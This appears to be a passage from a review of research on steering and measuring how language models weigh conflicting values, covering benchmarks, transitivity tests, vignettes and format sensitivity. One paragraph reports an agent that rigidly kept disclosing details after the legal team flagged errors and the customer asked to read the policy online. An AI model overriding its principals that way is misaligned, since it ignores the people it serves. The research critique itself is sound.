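*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses real online communities in place of short persona descriptions. It covers 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. For each shared topic, GPT-4o used 50 comments from each forum to write four-option questions and mark the answer that members of each forum would give. The researchers then steered 13 models towards one forum at a time. The best models chose the marked answer about 65% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Examples of a forum's views on the same topic usually helped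 more than its name alone, but the two Claude models did best with only the name.

The paper compares this with 81% for people, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure appears to be a chance-corrected agreement of 0.815 between GPT-4o's labels and those of four annotators. With the same kind of correction, 65% becomes about 0.53. People probably did better, but their task was easier because they chose between two options instead of four.

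A deeper problem is that each forum has only one correct answer per question. If a researcher built such a test from the face-recognition survey, the correct answers would be "strongly favour" for group A and "strongly oppose" for group B. The test would reward flattening within groups, because the caricature model would score 100% while a model that reproduced each group's real distribution would score 49%. Only 25 of the 50 people in group A and 24 of the 50 in group B hold their group's most common view.

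### Asking for a little or a lot

To test whether a model can be steered by different amounts, researchers need requests of different strengths. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 500 prompts and asked them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. The test covered 32 values, rights and duties.

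When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed in 48% of cases on whether a text supported or opposed the value. Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model rank each reply among five reference texts with known scores, repeated this three times and calculated the score that best fitted the rankings. Ranking reduced the disagreements to 29%, but the score of any single reply is still quite uncertain.

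The models fell into three groups by how far they could be steered. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions. GPT-4.1 and three others moved moderately. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially when told to reject values such as benevolence. Gemma 3, one of the most steerable models, was also the judge, so the judging may be biased towards its own way of expressing values.

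Steerability also varied by value. Conformity barely moved in either direction, while hedonism rose on request but was hard to lower. Security mostly fell because the models already endorsed it strongly by default, which left little room for it to rise. The same limit affects the steerability index.

These results show whether a model moves further when a user asks for more, but not whether it moves the right amount, because "slightly values" doesn't refer to any group of people whose answers the researchers had measured. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this in a separate experiment, where they built value profiles for 22 US groups from a small part of OpinionQA and used them to predict each group's most common answers. For Phi-4, accuracy rose from 51.2% with only the group's name to 55.7% with the profile. But because the test only covers the most common answers, a caricature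 that gave those answers to every member of a group would also get every prediction right.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, set numerical targets instead. They used three annotators' judgments to score responses to moral questions from 0 to 1 on each of six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority. A target might be 0.83 for care and 0.33 for authority. The correct response is the one whose scores are closest to the target by Euclidean distance, so a response can be incorrect because it shows too much care.

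When the prompt described the target, Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters both chose correctly about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They had particular trouble with targets that were low on every foundation, because they tended to prefer responses that scored high. Adams and colleagues got 58% to 59% by having the model score each response on each foundation, then using a distance calculation to choose. Each response had only three annotators, so label errors probably keep even an ideal model well below 100%. Still, the small difference between the two Llama models suggests that size alone doesn't make a model good at following precise weightings.

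### What else changes

A trade-off involves at least two values, so the most relevant experiments set more than one at a time. When Kim and colleagues asked models for two similar values, the effects roughly added up, but when the values were opposed, models tended to follow one request and fall short on the other. For example, models told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism often lowered one sharply and left the other nearly unchanged or slightly higher.

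When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the one set highest dominated. Requests to reject a value mostly weakened it without reversing it, and a value in tension with the dominant one could fall even when the prompt asked for more of it. A user who wanted strong privacy protection and some attention to safety might therefore get less safety than they asked for. The scores can't show how much safety was traded for how much privacy, because each value has its own scale and five points of privacy need not equal five points of safety.

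Side effects are common in steering generally. Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, length or vocabulary variety. None of these is a value, but a program can measure all of them without another model's judgment. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest side effects, with a median orthogonality of 0.718, meaning its change pointed about 46 degrees away from the requested change. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size but only slightly better at avoiding side effects.

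The same model made larger errors when a request went against a usual association. Its overall error was 0.404 for requests that followed the association, such as text that is harder to read and more formal, and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as text that is harder to read and less formal. This resembles the difficulty with liberals who support military spending, a combination that also goes against a usual association. In a simpler test with two attributes, reinforcement learning reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, but its average orthogonality did not improve (0.147 before, 0.160 after).

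When a model is steered toward one value, some changes in related values are realistic. People who care a lot about tradition also tend to care about conformity, so a model that shifts on both may be representing them well. *Steering Geometry* (2026) examines *steering vectors*, which change a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Some methods shifted related values as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values predicts. Others were about as accurate on the target value but shifted related values unpredictably. Testing only the target value would not reveal this difference.

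Realistic associations between values can still be wrong for a particular user. If a user asks for an answer that reflects tradition but says they dislike conformity, the model should follow what they said, not the average association. A good test would therefore include some requests that leave the other values open and some that specify them.

### What successful steering shows

Steering tests provide little information about how a model answers when nobody steers it. If a developer changed the midpoint model to give any answer a user requested but still say "neither" to everyone else, it could pass a steering test perfectly, and most of its users would still see no disagreement.

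Success may also reflect general skill at following instructions, since an instruction to put privacy first specifies most of what to write. A capable model could probably also argue for a weighting that nobody holds, such as one that counts privacy only on Tuesdays. Researchers could include such a weighting as a control. If a model followed it as well as it followed a common one, its success wouldn't be evidence that training had preserved the ways real people weigh values.

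When the prompt names a group or trait, the model has to supply more of the content itself and may supply a stereotype. In one example from Miehling and colleagues, the prompt gave Llama 3 8B the principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness" and asked whether it often started arguments. The model replied that it loved to provoke people, although many inconsiderate people avoid arguments. Models show the same problem on a larger scale when they exaggerate the differences between political parties in simulated surveys.

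A failure to steer a model is also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 may have resisted requests to reject benevolence because its developer trained it to refuse harmful roles, in which case a low steering score reflects a deliberate limit. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately and check whether the model also resists ordinary positions, such as opposition to face recognition.

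The best defence of steering tests is that users may not care where an assistant's answers come from. Suppose a resident wants help writing to the council about face recognition and says that privacy matters more to them than safety. The letter needs to reflect that weighting, and it makes no difference whether the model preserved the view during training or worked it out from the instruction. A steerable model also lets an undecided user ask for the same advice under two weightings and compare the results. For these uses, developers should measure how accurately the model follows a requested trade-off, including whether its answers shift by the right amount and what side effects the steering has.

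This defence depends on users stating their priorities or on the model finding them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility on six models that choose between two replies on a user's behalf, as reward models do in training. The user profiles combined answers from the World Values Survey with preferences about style, such as warm or cold and long or short. With a full profile, including about 200 statements of the user's values, the best models chose the right reply less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%.

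The study's design partly explains the second figure, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly when given just those facts. The first figure still suggests that models can have the necessary information and fail to use it. When the user's values and preferred style favored different replies, the models tended to follow style. A user who worries about surveillance but likes confident writing could therefore get a confident argument for more cameras, even though the profile contains their view on privacy.

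## Forced choices between conflicting values

A forced-choice test describes a situation in which the model can protect only one of two values and asks it to choose, whereas in a steering test the researcher tells the model which value to put first. One choice reveals very little, so researchers collect hundreds or thousands and use them to estimate a ranking of the values or a weight for each.

### From choices to a ranking

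*Mind the Gap* (2026) explains how this works for AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues built around dangerous AI behaviour such as seeking power. Each possible action supports some of 16 values. When a model picks an action, the values behind it win and the values behind the rejected action lose. The wins and losses then feed into an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. In its standard form, it predicts that value A beats value B with probability

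P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A value rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their contests.

Elo gives every value a number, so it produces a ranking even when the model's choices don't follow one. Suppose a model always chooses privacy over safety, safety over fairness, and fairness over privacy. Each value wins half its comparisons, so all three get about the same rating, as they would if the model chose at random.

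A model may rank values differently when it rates replies one at a time than when it chooses between them. *STONIC* (2026) describes a case in which a model endorsed one reply on its own, but a different reply won all eight head-to-head comparisons. Averaging the two results would hide this difference.

Forced choices also rule out compromise, which most people chose in the war experiment by Guzmán and colleagues. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) therefore gave people the same dilemmas in two versions, one with the original two options and one that added a compromise and a reframed alternative.

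### What orderly choices look like

Values can be ranked only if the choices are *transitive*. A model that judges a breach of privacy worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, must also judge a breach of privacy worse than disloyalty. A person with cyclic preferences can become a "money pump", paying a little for each of three swaps and ending up with what they had at the start.

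A model gives each answer with some probability, so a researcher has to decide how much inconsistency to allow. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three standards. P(x > y) is the probability that the model judges x morally worse than y.

- *A single ranking*: there is an order of the options that the model follows at least half the time on every pair.
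- *A firmly held ranking*: the model follows the order at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- *A mixture of rankings*: the model draws on several rankings, each of them transitive, and P(x > y) is the share of draws in which x comes above y.

For three options, the mixture standard amounts to a simple condition that must hold whichever way the options are labelled:

0 ≤ P(x > y) + P(y > z) − P(x > z) ≤ 1

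The upper limit holds because any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. If x beats y in 90% of the draws and y beats z in 90%, both must happen in at least 80%, so x must beat z in at least 80%. Seven options need further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues checked by computer whether some weighted average of all 5,040 possible rankings would reproduce a model's probabilities.

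The mixture standard matters for pluralism because people with consistent values can look inconsistent when their answers are combined. Suppose a town has three equal groups. The first ranks privacy above safety above fairness, the second ranks safety above fairness above privacy, and the third ranks fairness above privacy above safety. A model that answers each question as a randomly chosen resident would puts privacy above safety, safety above fairness, and fairness above privacy, each two thirds of the time. No single ranking fits these answers, but they meet the mixture standard, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

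*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in real models' choices can arise in the same way, when the researcher pools choices that follow several coherent orderings. A mixture test can tell such a model from one whose choices don't come from any set of coherent views, but it can't show that a model has preserved people's views. A model that always follows one ranking passes the test. So does a model that tosses a coin on every pair, because its answers match an equal mixture of all possible rankings.

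### Seven principles and five models

Wasson and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each principle had a one-sentence description of someone violating it, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

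The model read two violations and replied with the number of the one it judged morally worse. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of the seven principles with six blocks of violations, from the most to the least severe, and showed each pair in both orders. That gives 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in all. They took the probability of each choice from the first token of the model's reply.

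| Sets that met each standard | Single ranking | Firmly held ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (of 12) | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (of 12) | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (of 12) | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (of 12) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (of 12) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles only 0.24% of the time, so 36 consistent rankings out of 60 is far above chance. But the rankings were rarely firm, and swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block.

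The count of 26 includes both trivial and drastic changes. In 14 of the 30 combinations, the model had a complete ranking in both orders, so the two rankings can be compared pair by pair. They disagreed on at most 3 of the 21 pairs for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and on 17 to 20 pairs for Llama, Gemini and Grok. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first to second-to-last place.

If a verdict reverses when two situations trade places, the model has picked the same position both times. Position therefore decided nearly every choice that Llama, Gemini and Grok made in these cases, yet their choices still formed a ranking. This can happen if a model always picks the first situation and the prompts always list the seven principles in the same order. The model's choices then follow that order perfectly, so it meets all three standards without weighing anything. Wasson and colleagues accept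 that transitivity is necessary for weighing values but doesn't prove that a model weighed them.

The low score for mixtures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test allows almost no error. If the three probabilities are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97, the sum in the formula is 1.01 and the set fails, although the model is nearly certain of one ranking. At least three of the eight sets with a firmly held ranking failed the mixture test. Measuring how far each set was from the nearest mixture would show whether the other failures were equally small. Without that measurement, the results don't rule out the explanation in *Multiple latent orderings*, though they give it little support.

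All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method uses the probability of the first token. This requirement also excluded Claude, whose developer doesn't release those probabilities. The results may not apply to models that reason before they answer, which people now often use. Reasoning might make choices more orderly, or it might produce justifications for choices the model would have made anyway.

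### How averaging can invent a ranking

Researchers often average a model's choices over many prompts before looking for a ranking. Suppose a model compares x, y and z in two sets of prompts.

| | P(x > y) | P(y > z) | P(x > z) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | x above y, y above z, z above x |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 | y above x, z above y, x above z |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.525 | x above y above z |

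Both sets are cyclic, and the cycles run in opposite directions. Averaging them produces a consistent ranking that the model followed in neither set. It also hides that both sets fail the mixture test. The sum in the formula is outside the permitted range for the first set (1.70) and the second (−0.15), but inside it for the average (0.775).

Wasson and colleagues found this *aggregation artefact* in their own data. When they averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models met both the single-ranking and the mixture standards. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, with nearly the same order in between. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, though none of its 12 separate sets did.

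An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging can never turn a pass on the mixture test into a fail, but it can turn a fail into a pass. When the test is for a single ranking, averaging can cause either error. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set has a consistent ranking, but their average, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, is a cycle, so a researcher who saw only the average would call the model incoherent.

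The paper goes too far in calling the shared ranking illusory. It reports that the averaged rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the separate sets, but in its list of results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears in both orders of the fourth block. Averaging over the two orders also removes any preference for one position, so what remains should depend on the content. An averaged ranking that matches none of the separate ones is more worrying when researchers average over different situations, because a model may have good reason to rank the principles differently in each. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and situations at once, so their results can't separate the removal of position preference from the distortion caused by combining situations.

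People rated the physical-care violations as more serious than the loyalty violations in every block. Averaged over the six blocks, their ratings put physical care first, sanctity second, authority sixth and loyalty last, the same positions GPT-5.2 and Gemini gave them. The models may simply have recognised that killing cats is worse than telling a rude joke, so the averaged ranking is weak evidence of how they would weigh care against loyalty when the stakes are equal.

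### Weights instead of rankings

A ranking that puts privacy above safety doesn't show how much safety the model would give up for privacy. *Factorial vignettes* are short descriptions in which researchers vary several features at once to estimate how much each one affects a judgment.

Suppose a model rates camera schemes from 1 to 7. It gives a 4 to a scheme that prevents little crime and reduces privacy only a little. The rating rises to 6 if the scheme prevents more crime, falls to 1 if it reduces privacy more, and is 3 if it does both. In each case, preventing more crime adds 2 points and the greater loss of privacy subtracts 3, so this increase in privacy loss affects the rating 1.5 times as much as this increase in crime prevention.

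If the last rating were 1 instead of 3, preventing crime would add 2 points when the privacy cost was low and nothing when it was high. A standard regression would give a single average weight of 1 point for crime prevention, although the language model never applied that weight. Researchers therefore need to check whether the features interact.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) uses a larger design of this kind. Models play a leader who must decide whether to launch a war. The chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost are each either low or high, which makes 32 combinations. Twenty models judged every combination ten times under each of two conditions, for 12,800 judgments in total. Both levels of each feature appear equally often with every combination of the others, so the effect of each feature can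 be measured separately.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* compares such weights between eleven models and about 500 people per task, using ratings of tenants, job applicants, immigrants and wages. The study measures social bias rather than value conflict, but it shows how a fitted weight can mislead. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans on a five-point scale of how likely a landlord would be to invite an applicant to a viewing, while the post-trained Mistral model rated trans women 0.15 points higher. The models' wage ratings generally shifted less than people's did. Raising a salary from 4,800 to 13,600 euros moved people's ratings three points towards "unfairly high" on an 11-point scale.

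When the researchers gave the same models two other bias tests, in which the models answered ambiguous questions or continued a text, stereotypes reappeared. The reversed weights therefore may not mean that the models had overcome a human prejudice. The researchers suggest that words such as "trans" trigger approval that the models learned in post-training, but they didn't test this explanation directly. If it is correct, a large weight on privacy could also be partly a reaction to the word "privacy". A researcher could check this by describing the loss of privacy without using the word.

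Another approach starts from a theory of how people trade off goals. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The speaker can choose among eight replies, four descriptions and their negations. Each reply has a total value:

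total = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

Self-presentation is how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The probability of a reply is proportional to e^(α × total), where a higher α means the speaker picks the best reply more reliably. Researchers then find the weights that best explain the replies.

In a simplified version without self-presentation, suppose "terrible" scores 1 for informativeness and 0 for kindness, "amazing" scores 0 and 1, and "not amazing" scores 0.6 on both. If the two goals count equally and α is 5, the speaker says "not amazing" 45% of the time and each of the others 27%. If informativeness gets 80% of the weight, the speaker says "terrible" 71% of the time. A researcher who observes that 71% can infer the weight.

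Murthy and colleagues applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Telling a model to be informative or to be kind shifted its weights in the expected direction, but much further than the same instructions shift people's. Yoon and colleagues' participants still balanced the goals when told to pursue one. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), the balance they wanted to project was 0.49 when they aimed to inform and 0.37 when they aimed to be kind. The models came closer to choosing one goal over the other, an exaggeration similar to that of party differences in simulated surveys.

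When given no instruction, models that reasoned briefly scored 0.23 higher on this scale than models that didn't reason. This is another reason to be cautious about tests without reasoning. But some of the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were different models, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

The study also followed two small open models through post-training on two sets of feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback did. A developer who wants a different trade-off may therefore need to do more than change the feedback.

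The fitting procedure always produces weights, even if the theory describes the model badly. On new data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, but beating random weights is not a demanding test. A single set of weights can also hide disagreement. The same balanced weights could describe a model that says "terrible" half the time and "amazing" half the time, which preserves two opposing views, and a model that always says "not amazing", which merges them. The first model's variation would then count as randomness.

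### Right answers and right reasons

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Competence is hard to test because models' training data contains so much about familiar dilemmas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this as the "facsimile problem", in which a good answer may come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing patterns in the training data.

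Their remedy is to write unfamiliar cases and then vary them. In an example from UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when the lie protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week should make no difference. A competent model's answer should change with details like the party but not with details like the day. Factorial vignettes are well suited to this test. If a researcher adds the day of the week to the descriptions of camera schemes, the model should give it zero weight but still give some weight to how long the police keep the images.

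The presentation order in the transitivity study is also an irrelevant detail, yet for three of the five models it could outweigh every other factor. Wasson and colleagues propose transitivity as a minimum requirement for competence. A model could give a sensible argument for each of three choices that form a cycle, and a reader who saw only one of those choices would notice nothing wrong.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' ethical abilities and found that most focused on whether the verdict was correct. Most also used prepared scenarios that pointed out the morally relevant features, so the model didn't have to find them. Snoswell and colleagues object to scoring verdicts against a single correct answer where reasonable people disagree. Consistency tests avoid that problem because they don't require the researcher to decide which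 value should take priority.

### When written principles conflict

Developers try to settle some value conflicts in advance by writing a *model specification*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for conflicts that these documents leave open.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a user request that put the two values in conflict, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one example, a user about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, they had over 410,000 requests and identified a varied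 subset of 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to each request. The researchers scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), using a scale of example strategies that Claude 4 Opus wrote for each request. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six models score 5 on privacy and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

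To test whether disagreement between models indicates flaws in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five failed the check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which the models disagreed strongly. Some failures involved direct contradictions between principles. For instance, one principle requires the model to assume that users mean well, and another requires it to avoid information that could be dangerous. When a researcher with a plausible purpose asks for such information, the model violates one of these principles whether it helps or refuses.

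The size of the effect depends on who judges compliance. Three models acted as judges, and their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest levels of disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection counted as a failure. Difficult requests may cause both disagreement and failure, in which case a better-written specification would prevent only some of the failures. Still, the comparison among OpenAI's models is fairly good evidence, because they shared one specification. Disagreement between different companies' models is harder to interpret, because each company may have given its models clear but different rules.

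When the models disagreed, the values they expressed tended to differ by developer. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. As a group, the twelve models therefore preserve some variety in how to weigh values. However, the study scored only one reply per model to each request, so it can't show whether any single model would weigh the values differently on another run.

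### Is one consistent ranking a virtue?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, make the strongest case for consistency. They tested nine models as software agents that had to act or hold back, for example by stopping a chemical leak before the legal review was complete. They argue that an agent can't follow any set of values, whoever chooses them, unless it treats identical cases alike. One of their four measures is *decisiveness*:

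D = 1 − 4 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent acts, averaged over wordings of the same case. D is 1 if the agent always makes the same choice and 0 if it splits evenly between acting and not acting. The full measure averages D over five levels of stakes.

The decisiveness measure penalises distributional pluralism. Suppose the public splits 55 to 45 on whether the police should get some camera footage, and an agent approves identical requests 55% of the time. Its decisiveness is 1 − 4 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.01. Libert and colleagues multiply their four measures and take the fourth root, so the agent would score only 0.32 out of 1 overall, even with perfect scores on the other three. The majority model would get a perfect score for decisiveness.

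The penalty seems right for an agent that acts. Two residents with identical requests would have good reason to complain if only one got the footage, even if the ratio of approvals to refusals matched a survey. Models can also favor different values and still score similarly on the test. When a customer asked a financial service about its data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed an instruction to link to the policy instead. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80.

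Claude sometimes went from firm to rigid, insisting on disclosing the details even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training on their score could make models follow rules rigidly, and they recommend using it only for evaluation.

A single ranking looks more like flattening in an assistant that advises many people. If the assistant always puts safety above privacy, everyone gets that weighting, including those who would reject it. Haas and colleagues argue that widely used models should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments in parallel. Wasson and colleagues consider a firmly held ranking suited to high-stakes work governed by a protocol, and a mixture of rankings suited to a system that serves people with different values.

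Even a model that mixes rankings needs some consistency in when it switches between them. In the town with three equal groups, if a model picks a resident at random at the start of each conversation and answers every question as that resident, no conversation will contain a cycle. If it picks a new resident for every question, a conversation that covers all three comparisons has a (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3 chance of containing one. The two models have the same probabilities on every pair, so testing each question in a separate conversation can't distinguish them, even though the second would sometimes contradict itself within a conversation.

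A better test would include all the comparisons in one conversation and repeat that conversation many times. The choices within each conversation should fit one ranking unless the user gives a reason to change it, and the rankings should vary between conversations roughly as they do between people. The researcher could also specify a ranking at the start and check whether the model keeps to it, which would combine the transitivity test with a steering test.

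## Consistency across wordings, formats and framings

A model can answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded. Suppose a researcher writes a yes/no version of the face-recognition question in four wordings and asks each one 100 times. A "split model" says yes in half of its runs under every wording. A "wording-driven model" always says yes to two of the wordings and no to the other two. Both say yes 50% of the time overall, like an evenly divided town, but most of the cameras' supporters in a real town would still support them under a different wording. The wording-driven model's answers depend on the wording, so its 50% doesn't preserve anyone's trade-off between privacy and safety.

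### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

A model's answer should stay the same when the question is faithfully paraphrased, when the answer scale is reversed, or when the model is asked for an option's text instead of its number, because the question is still the same. Changing the stakes or facts creates a different question, so the answer may change too. For example, a model that supports cameras to prevent murder but not to prevent littering is weighing one value against another, which is better than ignoring the difference between the two cases.

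A change of role is harder to classify. An adviser to the police and an adviser to a resident can reasonably recommend different things, though they should agree on how often the cameras make mistakes. Changing the role can have a large effect. In *GYROval*, 20 models chose between two acceptable courses of action in 224 scenarios. They picked the more secular option, or the one giving individuals more freedom, 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. Each role had its own scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. The ranking of the models changed less across roles than chance would predict, so comparisons between models were more consistent than the scores.

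Wording and order sway people's answers too. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, note that survey researchers measure such shifts by giving each wording to a random part of the sample. A model that simulates survey respondents should therefore shift about as much as people do, and in the same direction. There is little reason to want an assistant's advice to shift with wording or order.

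### Format changes compared with differences between countries

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that answers stay stable when only the format changes, that a model's position on a few issues predicts its position on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer as people in a given country do. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

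One test of stability used 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point scales. One variation reversed the scale, and another asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. The resulting shifts were compared with the differences between 15 countries' answers, which have a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on the four-point scale. The shifts caused by format were often larger than this.

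The standard deviation between countries is a rough but fair yardstick, because two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 0.13, slightly more than one standard deviation. A format shift of that size could make a model that resembles one country seem to resemble another.

Khan and colleagues also looked for models' preferences without asking about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The five models then chose between the two versions in 100 pairs per dimension. The table shows how much the preferences shifted when the researchers changed the method. An asterisk marks shifts that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

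| | Comparing letters or rating each alone | 4, 5 or 6 scale points | Role | Asking for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
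| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The columns for comparison and reasons show differences between two averages, while those for scale points and role show standard deviations of three averages.

Asking for two or three sentences of reasons had the largest effects. This change is more than cosmetic, because writing reasons first may bring in considerations that would otherwise be left out of the rating. However, the prompt's instructions put the reasons before the rating while its layout put the rating on top, so some models may have rated first and justified the rating afterwards.

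The role effects are also weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. Khan and colleagues thought the roles they chose (hiring manager, job applicant and career coach) should not affect the judgment, but the prompt described the manager's organisation as "focused on improvement and progress", which is a fair reason to prefer a long-term outlook. The shifts from changing the number of scale points are harder to justify, but they were much smaller.

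### Predicting other values and imitating countries

To test whether some values predict others, Khan and colleagues had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, with 13 countries per model. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then grouped them again using only some of the dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance.

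In survey results from real countries, a country's position on one dimension was also a poor guide to its position on the others, so the problem isn't peculiar to models. A match on privacy and safety is therefore poor evidence of a match on family or religion.

For the steering test, each model answered the GlobalOpinionQA questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. Khan and colleagues treated each set of answers as a point in space and calculated

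ratio = average distance between models and countries / average distance between countries

The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from earlier work and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using examples of human answers. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38, respectively. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country than a model told to represent it.

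But the paper compares a model's single answers with figures for whole countries, and it doesn't explain how each country's answers were combined into one number. If that number is an average, the ratio will be high for anyone who answers as an individual. On the face-recognition question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the town's average is 0.55 and the neighbouring town's is 0.45, a gap of 0.10. A randomly chosen resident is typically 0.42 from their own town's average. The midpoint model is only 0.05 away, so it scores better than a typical resident, even though a test of pluralism should detect this kind of flattening.

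With a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries are typically about 0.16 apart on a question. If individuals are typically about 0.3 from their own country's average, a real person would have a ratio of about 2. The optimised prompt's ratio of 1.94 is therefore no evidence that the models' answers were less human-like than a real person's.

The 6.14 is too large for this explanation. It implies a typical distance of about 0.99 per question when the maximum is 1, and even random answers would usually be much closer. Either these countries differ less than the 0.114 suggests, or the researchers scored the models' answers differently from the countries' answers. The distance between real individuals and their own country would be a better baseline.

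### The dispute over the value of lives

Khan and colleagues' most quoted result concerns a much-discussed claim that language models value some people's lives more than others'. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic mug, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ(x):

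P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

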